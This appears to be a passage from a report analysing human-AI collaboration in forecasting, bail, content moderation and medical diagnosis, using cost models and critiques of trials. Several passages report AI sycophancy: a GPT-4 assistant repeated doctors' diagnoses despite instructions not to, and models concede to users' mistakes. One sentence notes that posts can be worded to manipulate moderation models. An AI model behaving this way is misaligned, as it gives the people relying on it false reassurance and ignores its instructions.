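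A similar calculation works for the Kickstarter tournament. If two rankings score 0.74 and 0.45 and have a correlation of ρ with each other, an equal blend of them scores roughly

(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2ρ).

The reported 0.67 implies that ρ was about 0.58. The equal blend would have beaten the model only if ρ had been below about 0.29. The investor's ranking was apparently both less accurate than the model's and too similar to it for an equal blend to help. Giving the investor less weight would have avoided most of the harm but gained almost nothing.

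So the weaker party's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will help. In *Merging lists of diagnoses* above, the physicians were weaker than most of the models, but they got different cases right. The investor had the same summaries as the model and no visible advantage in reading them. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among AI systems. On 113 forecasting questions, Grok 4 was the third most accurate of five models, but removing it worsened the best combination the most, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models.

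Keeping the judgements separate helps preserve these differences. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast first, the models' contribution to the blend fell by about half. Tao and colleagues also showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price, which roughly halved the model's disagreement with the market. Its score improved but remained worse than the market's. An AI that sees the human forecast can thus become more accurate but add less to the combined forecast. Forecasters who consult an AI while they work may lose some of their independence in the same way.

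An institution can test for this before it adopts a blend by recording both parties' separate answers on past cases and checking whether the weaker party's disagreements pointed towards the correct answer. It should then test the chosen weights on new cases, because the weights that worked best on past cases may not keep working.

### Averaging moral positions

In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, Vito Trianni, one of Zöller's co-authors, suggests that the approach could also work in the legal system. It might work for the factual parts of legal decisions. But averaging improves an estimate because errors in opposite directions cancel out, and when two people disagree about how much liberty matters, their differences may not be errors.

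Averaging two moral positions can also lead to a policy that neither side would choose. In the earlier example of 1,000 arrestees, the best policy depended on how many needless bails are as bad as one wrong release. Suppose a judge's answer is 0.5 and an AI system's is 20. The judge would release everyone, and the AI would impose bail on everyone. The average of their answers is 10.25, which makes decider A's policy of imposing bail on 350 people the best.

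The result also depends on how the court phrases the question. If it asked instead how many wrong releases are as bad as one needless bail, the judge's answer would be 2 and the AI's 0.05, which average to 1.025. That favours decider B, who imposes bail on only 180 people. The two moral positions have not changed, but the court's choice of units has changed who is released. A court could adopt one of these averages as a political compromise, but could not defend it as more accurate.

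A court can avoid this problem by averaging only the forecasts. Suppose the judge puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 20 per cent and the AI puts it at 40 per cent. If the past records of the judge and the AI support equal weights, the combined forecast is 30 per cent. If a wrong release is r times as bad as a needless bail, bail is better when the chance of missing court exceeds 1/(1 + r). With r at 2, the threshold is 33 per cent and the defendant is released, but with r at 5, it is 17 per cent and he gets bail. The court would still have to choose r and learn the forecast weights despite selective labels.

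## Sending some cases to people in content moderation

Averaging two judgements requires both the person and the AI to judge every case. Large online platforms receive too many posts for that, so they use routing, in which an AI system decides most posts alone and people decide the rest. This can work better than relying on either alone, but only if the platform sends people the right posts and they judge them well.

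### From post to appeal

When someone publishes a post, a model estimates the probability that it breaks a rule. The platform removes posts that score above an upper threshold, keeps those that score below a lower one, and queues the rest for human reviewers. If the platform removes a post, its author can usually appeal.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google staff, explains that checking every post with a large language model is often too slow and expensive. Platforms can check everything with smaller models and use the large language model only for grey areas such as sarcasm. The large language model can also summarise long threads for reviewers and draft explanations of their decisions. According to Neumann and colleagues, human moderators now mostly handle edge cases and appeals, and label training data.

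### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the AI would get a post wrong with probability p, and a reviewer would get it wrong with probability q. A wrong decision costs C and a review costs k. Leaving the post to the AI costs pC on average, and sending it to the reviewer costs k + qC. The platform should therefore send it when

p − q > k/C.

If a wrong decision costs $5 and a review costs 50 cents, k/C is 0.1. A reviewer who is wrong 4 per cent of the time should then get the posts on which the AI's chance of error is above 14 per cent. Here is an invented batch of 1,000 posts:

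| Posts | AI's error rate | Cost per post if the AI decides | Cost per post if a reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 2% | $0.10 | $0.70 |
| 150 unclear | 20% | $1.00 | $0.70 |
| 50 hard | 45% | $2.25 | $0.70 |

The AI alone would cost $342.50 and make about 68 errors. Reviewers alone would cost $700 and make 40 errors. Sending only the unclear and hard posts to reviewers would cost $220 and result in 24 errors. This complementarity arises because the AI is better at the easy posts and the reviewers are better at the others.

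With these costs, the same calculation gives both thresholds, and the platform should send reviewers any post with between a 14 and an 86 per cent chance of breaking the rules. But wrongly leaving up a threat may be much worse than wrongly removing a joke, so someone has to choose the cost of each error, as with bail. If a missed violation costs $20 and a wrongful removal still costs $5, the range for review becomes about 4 to 77 per cent.

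If reviewers don't have time for every post that meets the condition, the platform should start with the posts where (p − q)C is largest, which may not be the ones the AI is least sure about. For example, if missing a death threat costs $100 and a mistake about an insult costs $5, reviewers should check a possible threat with a 15 per cent chance of error before a possible insult with a 45 per cent chance of error.

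### When the estimates are wrong

The platform has to estimate p, usually from the model's own confidence. Suppose the model is overconfident, and its confidence scores imply a 2 per cent error rate on the 150 unclear posts when the true rate is 20 per cent. The platform will leave those posts to the AI, its costs will rise from $220 to $265, and it will make 48 errors, more than reviewers would make alone.

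Such overconfidence is common when a model rates posts unlike those it was trained on. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Wikipedia comments and ran it on Reddit. Of the comments it rated at least 93 per cent likely to be toxic, only 58 per cent were toxic according to human labels. A platform that removed all of these comments would have made 42 errors per hundred removals, when the scores implied at most 7.

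The platform may not notice the problem during ordinary operation. If the model confidently leaves a post up, nobody reviews it unless a user complains, so the platform has a selective labels problem of its own. It can reduce this by sending reviewers a small random sample of the posts it would normally leave to the AI.

The other estimate, q, is easier to overlook. Posts that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. If reviewers are wrong on 40 per cent of the 50 hard posts, they are still more accurate than the AI, but p − q is only 0.05, so a review isn't worth its cost. A platform that escalates every post on which the AI has low confidence will send those posts to reviewers anyway.

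*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Zefr, a company that checks videos for advertisers, provides a real estimate of q. The researchers used 1,500 social media videos that professional reviewers had labelled in three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. They scored reviewers and models by F1, which combines the share of flagged videos that deserved a flag with the share of risky videos that got one. Reviewers scored 0.98 and cost $974. Six models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.86 and 0.91 and cost between $25 and $459.

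The published figures imply that reviewers were wrong on about 3 per cent of videos, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the two best models, on about 10 per cent. If people had rechecked every video, they would have removed about 118 errors, at a cost of roughly $8 each. Human review was therefore worthwhile on average if a wrong label cost the company more than about $8. Better models would raise the cost of removing each error, because there would be fewer errors to remove.

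The reviewers had an advantage in this comparison. The models were scored against the reviewers' own labels, with some corrections by a senior colleague. That colleague also measured the reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of their work, and may have been inclined to agree with it. Most of the questions were close to factual, such as whether a video features alcohol, and an error rate of 3 per cent on those is weak evidence of how often reviewers misjudge a slur. Levi and colleagues recommend combining people with AI but did not test a team.

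### Learning when to escalate

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, many of them also at Zefr, trained a separate model to predict when a language model's moderation decision would be wrong. The language model answered each question with a digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive and 3 if the policy's definition did not settle the case. The predictor then used three kinds of signal:

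- **Answer probabilities:** how much probability the language model gave its chosen answer, how far ahead of the second choice it was, and how evenly the model spread probability over the options (the entropy).
- **Stated confidence:** a number from 0 to 100 and a band from very low to very high.
- **Declared uncertainty:** whether the language model answered 2 or 3.

Bachar and colleagues also asked the language models to reason step by step, but this made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate. The predictor was a ridge regression, a simple linear method that discourages large weights, trained on posts with known labels. The system escalated any post whose predicted chance of a correct answer fell below a threshold.

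They tested nine language models on the 1,500 Zefr videos and seven of them on 1,680 English texts from OpenAI, covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They compared the predictor with always trusting the language model, and with three simple rules that each used one of the answer-probability signals. Some of the reported costs were:

| Language model and data | Always trust | Best simple rule | Learned predictor |
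|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, texts | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| GPT-4o, texts | $127 | $74 | $51 |
| GPT-4o-mini, videos | $42 | $37 | $22 |
| GPT-4o, videos | $42 | $40 | $29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, videos | $42 | $80 | $45 |

On the texts, the predictor had the lowest cost for all seven language models. On the videos, it beat the simple rules for six of nine models, but for two its cost was higher than that of always trusting the AI. It was also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones on the videos, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.89, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the texts.

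These savings depend on human reviewers being perfect. Bachar and colleagues treated the human labels as correct and assumed that a reviewer fixes every error the system escalates, which sets q to zero in the routing rule. People alone would then make no errors, so the team could be cheaper than people but never more accurate. The study compared the team with the AI alone and did not measure how people would do on their own.

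The cost formula also exaggerates the savings over always trusting the AI. If the system escalates an error and the reviewer fixes it, the platform pays k for the review and avoids the loss C. The correct cost is k, but the formula uses k − C. It therefore counts the avoided loss twice, first by leaving the error out of the missed errors and then by subtracting C.

The effect is large. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the test set had about 900 cases, including 150 errors. The published accuracy scores imply that the system escalated about 105 of those errors along with 43 correct answers, and missed 45 errors. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. In units of one error, always trusting the AI costs 150. Escalation costs

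45 + (0.64 × 148) ≈ 140.

That is a saving of about 7 per cent, compared with the 70 per cent in the table. The saving would disappear if reviewers got more than about 7 per cent of the escalated posts wrong. The formula also leads to too many reviews because it makes escalation look worthwhile for any post with more than a 32 per cent chance of error, while the routing rule requires a chance of more than 64 per cent even if reviewers are perfect.

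The predictor is still useful. On the same corrected basis, the best simple rule would have cost about 245, so learning from several signals was much better than relying on one. The cost of a review was also unusually high relative to that of an error in this study. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the same escalations would save about 60 per cent, again assuming perfect reviewers.

The cost of an error was based on Zefr's projected loss of customers, which is reasonable for a firm that serves advertisers. This measure leaves out the harm to a person whose post a platform wrongly removes, or to someone who receives a threat. A public platform that copied the method would need to choose its own measure of the harm from errors.

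An answer of 3 may be the most interesting signal for value-laden decisions. Bachar and colleagues suggest that cases with missing evidence should go to senior reviewers, while cases the policy does not settle should lead to a change in the policy. Moderators cannot fix an unclear rule by applying it to one post at a time.

### Choosing the AI's cases in advance

Lai and colleagues tested an earlier approach, conditional delegation, in which people decide beforehand which kinds of posts the AI may handle. They asked 240 crowdworkers to write at least ten keyword rules each. The system reported a comment if it contained a keyword and the model rated it toxic. Participants could search real comments to see how a rule would work, and most could also see the model's predictions. A comparison group wrote rules that reported every comment containing a keyword, as volunteer moderators on Reddit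 already do.

On Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, the combination was more precise than either the model or the keyword rules alone. One of the best rules was the word "you", which would be a poor filter by itself but worked well with the model because the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. On Reddit, the combination beat the model but not the keyword rules. Showing people the words that most influenced the model slightly worsened the results there, apparently because it led some to choose a swear word that Reddit users often write without hostility.

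Lai and colleagues compared the team with both the model alone and people alone, but the "people alone" condition used keyword lists instead of having people judge each comment. They also measured mainly precision, so missing toxic comments that contained no keyword didn't lower any method's score. The model was a small classifier that predates today's language models, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. They still show that people with no special training could recognise some of the areas where a model was reliable, at least when the model was already fairly good.

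### Language models as helpers

Language models can also help the people who report posts, add context to posts or write moderation rules. Three recent papers cover these uses, but none compares a human-AI team with both the person alone and the AI alone.

**Reporting illegal content.** The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal posts and explain why they are illegal. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, 2026) had 450 people in Germany report posts on a simulated social network and choose the relevant provision of German law. One group had no AI help, another saw a single provision suggested by the AI with a reason, and a third saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. Each person with AI help reported two illegal posts, and the researchers arranged for the AI to be right about one and wrong about the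 other.

| Correct provision chosen | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The arguments helped people greatly when the AI was wrong, while the difference when it was right could be due to chance. If these rates held elsewhere, presenting arguments would be better than giving a single suggestion whenever the AI was wrong on more than about 14 per cent of posts. People also took longer to decide with arguments. When the AI was right, their median time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 with a single suggestion. The AI's most damaging errors were plausible ones, such as suggesting incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred. People were much better at rejecting a provision unrelated to the post.

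Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two groups with AI help, so they could not tell whether either kind of help improved accuracy over no help. The AI's accuracy was set at 50 per cent by design, so it is not a useful baseline. They did compare all three groups on the quality of people's written explanations and found no reliable difference.

**Writing community notes.** On X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and the platform shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) asked 893 people to write notes on political posts and then revise them after feedback from GPT-4. The feedback consisted of arguments against the note, support for it or a simple restatement of it. Another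 1,354 Democrats and Republicans rated how helpful the original and revised notes were.

Writers were less likely to use argumentative feedback, but those who used it tended to improve their notes the most. The advantage over supportive feedback was clear among Republican raters and almost zero among Democratic ones. The researchers assigned the type of feedback at random, but each writer chose how much of it to use. More careful writers may both take criticism seriously and revise well, so persuading other writers to use such feedback might help less.

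This design compares a person's note before and after AI help, so it can show augmentation at most. It also measures helpfulness, not accuracy. The study included no notes written by the AI alone, and the AI might have done better without the writers. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite a study by De and colleagues in which raters found AI-written notes significantly more helpful than human ones.

A community can also paste its rules into a prompt and ask a language model to apply them. Moderators can then change the policy by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model. Neumann and colleagues argue that this gives moderators less control than it appears to, because the model's developer has usually given it instructions that take priority, and users can sometimes word a post to manipulate the model. They also worry that volunteers who stop applying the rules will lose the knowledge they need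 to revise them, and that communities will start writing rules to suit the model. These risks are plausible, but the paper reports no experiment on people, AI or teams.

### Whether context-heavy cases belong to people

A common view is that AI should handle obvious violations and people should handle sarcasm, reclaimed slurs and local politics. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) argue for a "human-first approach" on these grounds in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*. They combined ten collections of human-labeled posts, on which OpenAI's moderation tool scored an F1 of 0.77 and Meta's Llama Guard scored 0.74. Both tools often missed subtle sexism and racism.

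But this shows only that the tools disagreed with the human labels, not that people would have done better, since no people took the test. A model that Machlovi and colleagues trained on the same collections scored 0.89, which suggests that the tools disagreed partly because they hadn't learned how these raters applied the labels. Some of the labels are also doubtful. One collection labels "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" as hateful or offensive, and three of the four models were marked wrong for calling it safe.

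Inconsistency among human reviewers is another reason for caution. Kath and colleagues cite research in which people agreed only moderately about whether subtly toxic statements were harmful, and another study in which ratings of harm varied with the rater's psychological traits. Professionals working under a single policy also disagree, as the five fluent reviewers did when they kept reversing one another over an Arabic post. Reviewers seem to be most reliable on nearly factual questions, which AI also increasingly handles well.

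Disagreement between reviewers puts a lower limit on their error rate, q. If two reviewers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 30 per cent of escalated posts, their average error rate is at least 15 per cent. With k/C at 0.1, the AI would have to be wrong on more than 25 per cent of those posts before a review was worthwhile. A platform can measure disagreement cheaply by giving some of the queue to two reviewers who don't see each other's answers. The true error rate may be higher than the disagreement suggests, since two reviewers can also make the same mistake.

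Time pressure and fatigue could raise q further. Kath and colleagues describe reviewers as often overwhelmed by the number of cases and by complicated policies, but neither they nor the studies above measured how error rates change over a shift or as the queue grows. In the earlier example, a review costs 50 cents and reviewers are wrong 4 per cent of the time, for a total of 70 cents per post. If managers double the pace, each review costs 25 cents, but if errors then rise to 10 per cent, the total increases to 75 cents.

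Routing may make reviewers' work harder. Once the AI handles the easy posts, reviewers spend all day on ambiguous or disturbing ones, and an error rate measured on an ordinary mix of posts will be too low. Levi and colleagues note that such content harms moderators' well-being, but their estimate of the cost of review includes only paid time.

Sending context-heavy posts to people is most justified when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, such as how a community uses a word, or has the authority to depart from a bad rule. In the Kenyan "tugeges" case, the moderator who handled the appeal followed the same slur list as the automated system, so the review added nothing. A Kenyan reviewer who could question the list might have restored the comment months earlier. But if two well-informed reviewers disagree because they weigh free expression and protection from abuse differently, p and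 q have no definite values until someone decides what the policy should be.

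## Giving advice to the person who decides in medicine and forecasting

Merging and routing both use a rule to decide whose judgement counts. In the most common arrangement, the AI only advises and the person decides, so she can consider things no rule covers, such as a patient's fears. In recent medical trials, advice from language models has often made doctors more accurate, but rarely more accurate than the model alone.

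### Choices within advice

If the AI gives its opinion first, the person may anchor on it and keep her own judgement too close to it. If she answers first, her judgement is independent, but she may then cling to it, as the radiologists in the knee MRI study apparently did. An AI can also advise continuously while a doctor questions a patient, so it affects what she asks as well as what she concludes.

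The AI can give a verdict, such as a diagnosis or a probability, or only evidence that bears on the decision. A verdict is quick to use and easy to copy. Evidence takes longer to read, but the person has to reach her own conclusion. Having to do this seemed to protect people from the AI's errors in the experiment on reporting illegal posts.

The exchange can end with the AI's advice or continue as a conversation. A doctor who can reply may correct a misreading or ask why the AI ruled something out. But language models tend to agree with their users, so her replies can also lead the AI to adopt her mistake.

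### The AI's opinion before or after the doctor's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of the order of opinions in a trial with 70 American doctors, nearly all of them specialists in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

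The AI, GPT-4 with a long set of instructions, analysed the case and then produced a table of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short criticism of each diagnosis. Doctors could discuss any of this with the AI before submitting their answers. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, and then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

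Physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written them.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors with the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors with the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90 per cent for the AI alone, which appears to be its median score rather than its average. Both groups clearly did better than with ordinary resources. The three-point difference between them could be due to chance, since the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. The AI's score comes from 30 answers and did not differ significantly from the teams' scores. The trial therefore found augmentation and no sign of complementarity.

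The 75 per cent baseline is the average of the first answers from the 43 doctors who saw the AI second. These doctors gained about seven points after seeing the AI, but some of that gain may have come from taking another look at the case. A comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how much.

Only four of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient. When doctors saw the AI second, their score on these parts rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent. Everett and colleagues point out that a hospital would need to know how serious such declines are before adopting the system. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these parts than doctors who saw it second (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 16). This is some evidence for putting the AI first, though it comes from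 one of several comparisons in a small trial.

The trial also suggests why going second may have made the AI less useful. The AI was instructed to ignore the doctor's answers when forming its own opinion, but it did not always do so. Its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of 29 cases where the doctor answered first, compared with 3 per cent of 29 matching cases where the AI answered first. An AI that repeats a doctor's diagnoses gives her false reassurance, and its errors become more like hers. A hospital could probably avoid this by having the AI write its analysis before it receives the doctor's and showing it to her afterwards, although the trial did not test that.

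Conversation was less important than the study's design implied. A third of the doctors who saw the AI second only pasted in the case and their answers, yet all of them changed something after reading its analysis. One doctor in the other group did correct an error through conversation. The AI had said a patient had a fever, and when the doctor objected, it conceded that 99.6 °F is too low to count as one. A model that gives way easily might also have conceded if the doctor had been wrong.

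An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used the same cases with ordinary GPT-4. Doctors who had access to it did not do significantly better than those who didn't, even though GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for doctors with ordinary resources. Everett and colleagues credit their better results to the redesigned system. That is plausible, but fewer of their doctors were new to generative AI: 8 per cent had never used it, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial. Researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to the ordinary or the redesigned version to separate the two explanations.

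### Advice during a consultation

A doctor reading a written case is given all the relevant facts, but has to ask a real patient for them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Madrid conduct 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The researchers chose 40 difficult cases. In 140 of the consultations, selected at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform.

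Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 65 per cent of consultations without the assistant and 75 per cent with it. Adjusted for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 12 percentage points (confidence interval 3 to 23). The doctor's first choice was correct in 51 per cent of consultations without the assistant and 56 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the AI alone, so this trial also found augmentation without evidence of complementarity.

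The published counts allow a rough split according to whether the AI's main suggestion was right:

| Doctor's first diagnosis correct | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 47 of 73 (64%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| With the assistant | 73 of 89 (82%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

In the consultations without the assistant, the AI ran in the background, but doctors could not see its suggestions. The assistant seems to have helped doctors when it was right and hurt their performance when it was wrong, and it was right often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses.

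When the AI was wrong, assisted doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who could not see its suggestion made the same error in 19 of 47, so not all 29 errors can be attributed to the AI. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −3 to 37, so the trial could not establish that seeing a wrong suggestion made doctors more likely to make the same error. Trials in which researchers plant errors in the AI's advice can measure this effect more precisely.

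Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. These figures almost certainly exaggerate the contrast. The researchers called a case hard if doctors without the assistant got it wrong, and each case had only about three such attempts. Some cases therefore looked hard because those few doctors happened to do badly, and another group would have done better with or without AI. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis for later trials.

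The comparison also favored the AI because doctors could not look anything up in either condition. The gain should be smaller in a practice whose doctors already use good reference tools. The assistant's maker, Medsys AI, is also among the paper's listed author affiliations.

### Faster diagnosis without better diagnosis

The ALLIANCE trial, by Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, let its comparison group look things up. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three cases of rheumatic disease taken from published reports. Half used Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in Europe for medical use, and half used their ordinary resources.

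| | With Prof. Valmed | With ordinary resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The before-and-after figures in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) show why a comparison group matters. If the study had only tested doctors before and after they used the software, the software would have appeared to produce a gain of 11 percentage points. Doctors using ordinary resources gained just as much, though they took more than twice as long.

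The software was right only 33.3 per cent of the time on its own, so doctors had little to gain from following it, even with better collaboration. The trial also had only three cases, all of rare or unusual diseases, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The software might do better or worse on the patients these physicians usually see.

Saving almost two minutes per case is a benefit if doctors use the time well, but they may stop investigating too soon. With the software, doctors' average confidence rose from 39 to 57 per cent, while their accuracy rose only from 22 to 33 per cent. A doctor who is 57 per cent sure may skip a test she would have ordered if she had known she was right only a third of the time. Doctors with ordinary resources were also overconfident, so the software did not create the problem.

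An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had a very different result. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that students with a language model outperformed both students with conventional resources and the model alone, which is complementarity. The students also spent much longer on each case with the model, 505 seconds compared with 287. Perhaps they questioned the model's answers while the physicians in the later trial mostly accepted them. But the two trials used different AI systems and participants, so the extra time may not explain the difference in results.

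### How far AI alone has moved ahead

The teams in these trials mostly used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and AI has improved greatly since. A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 better shows the present gap. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors. It decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

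EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the scores:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The study compared the AI with individual general physicians and did not test a team. Specialists might have scored higher, particularly on the complex cases, which few generalists see. The AI was also far ahead on the emergency cases, which are more relevant to ordinary practice. An OpenAI model had a narrower lead in an earlier study of emergency patients, with a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

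An accuracy gap as large as Microsoft's makes it hard for a physician advised by an AI to do better than the AI alone. If their errors are unrelated, then among 100 complex cases, only the physician would be right in about 6 (17 × 0.36), and only the AI in about 53 (83 × 0.64). A physician who corrected the AI in all 6 of the first group would still do worse than the AI if she wrongly overrode it in more than 6 of the 53. For the emergency cases, the figures are about 9 and 42. If the cases the AI gets wrong are also hard for physicians, physicians could correct even fewer of its errors.

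These calculations cover cases in which the physician and the AI have the same information. In a hospital, the physician may also notice that a patient is confused or is hiding something from his family. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study will test the AI under more realistic conditions, but it won't show what physicians do with its advice.

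### Deciding on treatment

After making a correct diagnosis, a doctor still has to decide what to do. In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), the physician Andrew Parsons describes diagnosis as largely matching a patient to a known pattern. Managing the illness means choosing among several reasonable tests and treatments, and the best choice depends on the patient's circumstances and wishes as well as the disease.

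A hypothetical drug lowers a patient's chance of a stroke over the next year from 5 to 3 per cent but raises his chance of a serious bleed from 1 to 4 per cent. Among 100 such patients, it prevents two strokes and causes three bleeds, so it is worth taking if a stroke is more than 1.5 times as bad as a bleed. A patient who dreads disability might consider a stroke four times as bad and take the drug, while one who once nearly died of a bleed might consider the two equally bad and refuse it. Neither has made a mistake, and even an AI with accurate figures for all four risks could not choose for them without information about how they weigh the two harms. The cost of the drug and the nuisance of taking it daily could also change the answer.

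This means that choosing a treatment involves value judgments even when the diagnosis is certain. But doctors aren't necessarily better at making them than AI. A language model can ask a patient what he fears most, which a hurried doctor may not do. Parsons and his co-author Rodman instead base much of their case on the argument that an AI cannot bear responsibility, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). A doctor could accept that responsibility and still follow the AI's recommendation in most cases.

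Goh and colleagues ran the main trial of AI advice on managing patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 92 practising physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on five cases based on real patients. The cases revealed information in stages, as it would arrive in practice, and the physicians wrote out what they would do. Experts had written a scoring guide for each case. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. They scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone.

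On this trial's measure, advice improved management decisions as well as diagnoses. The improvement cannot have come only from copying a diagnosis, since the questions were about what to do next. But physicians with GPT-4 may have scored higher partly because they spent longer on each case and wrote fuller answers, which can earn more points on a checklist.

Newer models have since outperformed physicians on this kind of task too. Brodeur and colleagues, who ran the emergency study above, also tested OpenAI's o1 on management cases, where it scored 89 per cent and physicians scored 34 per cent. They tested the model alone, so the result shows how good its advice could be but not how well physicians would use it. It also casts doubt on the idea that AI should diagnose and leave the management plan to doctors because they are better at planning.

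Expert scoring guides have the limits of any expert panel. A doctor can earn points for mentioning the patient's wishes, but the patient in a written case cannot answer questions, change his mind or regret his choice. If a guide awarded points for prescribing the invented drug above, a doctor who correctly respected the second patient's refusal would lose them. A better trial would record, before treatment, how real patients weigh the possible outcomes, and score each decision by how well it fits the patient's priorities. None of the trials above did this. Their results are good evidence about medical knowledge and planning, but much weaker evidence about whether advice helps doctors weigh one harm against another for a patient.

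### Forecasters who consult a model

In an early experiment on AI advice in 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult an assistant. Some had a version of GPT-4 told to reason like the best human forecasters. Others had a version that the researchers deliberately made overconfident and inclined to ignore base rates. Both groups were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a comparison group whose weaker model gave no forecasts.

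Surprisingly, the biased assistant helped. People may have benefited from its facts and arguments while discounting its numbers, or they may have thought harder because they had something to argue with. Six questions are too few to tell, and the AI systems are now outdated.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study of how people use such advice. Students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three on live questions from Polymarket, and each person entered their own forecast. Twelve teams had no AI, and fourteen could converse with one of four language models. Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had worked. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

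| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Mostly copied the AI | 24 | 10.4 |
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Used the AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |

The people who reasoned back and forth outperformed the best individual models, which scored 4.6. Ming's notes suggest that they explored what might make a forecast wrong, such as an unexpected event, and relied on the model for data. Their average was slightly worse than the market's, although the paper describes them as matching or exceeding it.

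People who used the AI to check a guess did worse than people with no AI, and worse than the 25 they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their reasoning rather than challenge it. This can greatly worsen a Brier score. If a forecaster moves from 70 to 95 per cent because the model's answer supports hers, her score improves from 9 to 0.25 if she is right but worsens from 49 to 90 if she is wrong.

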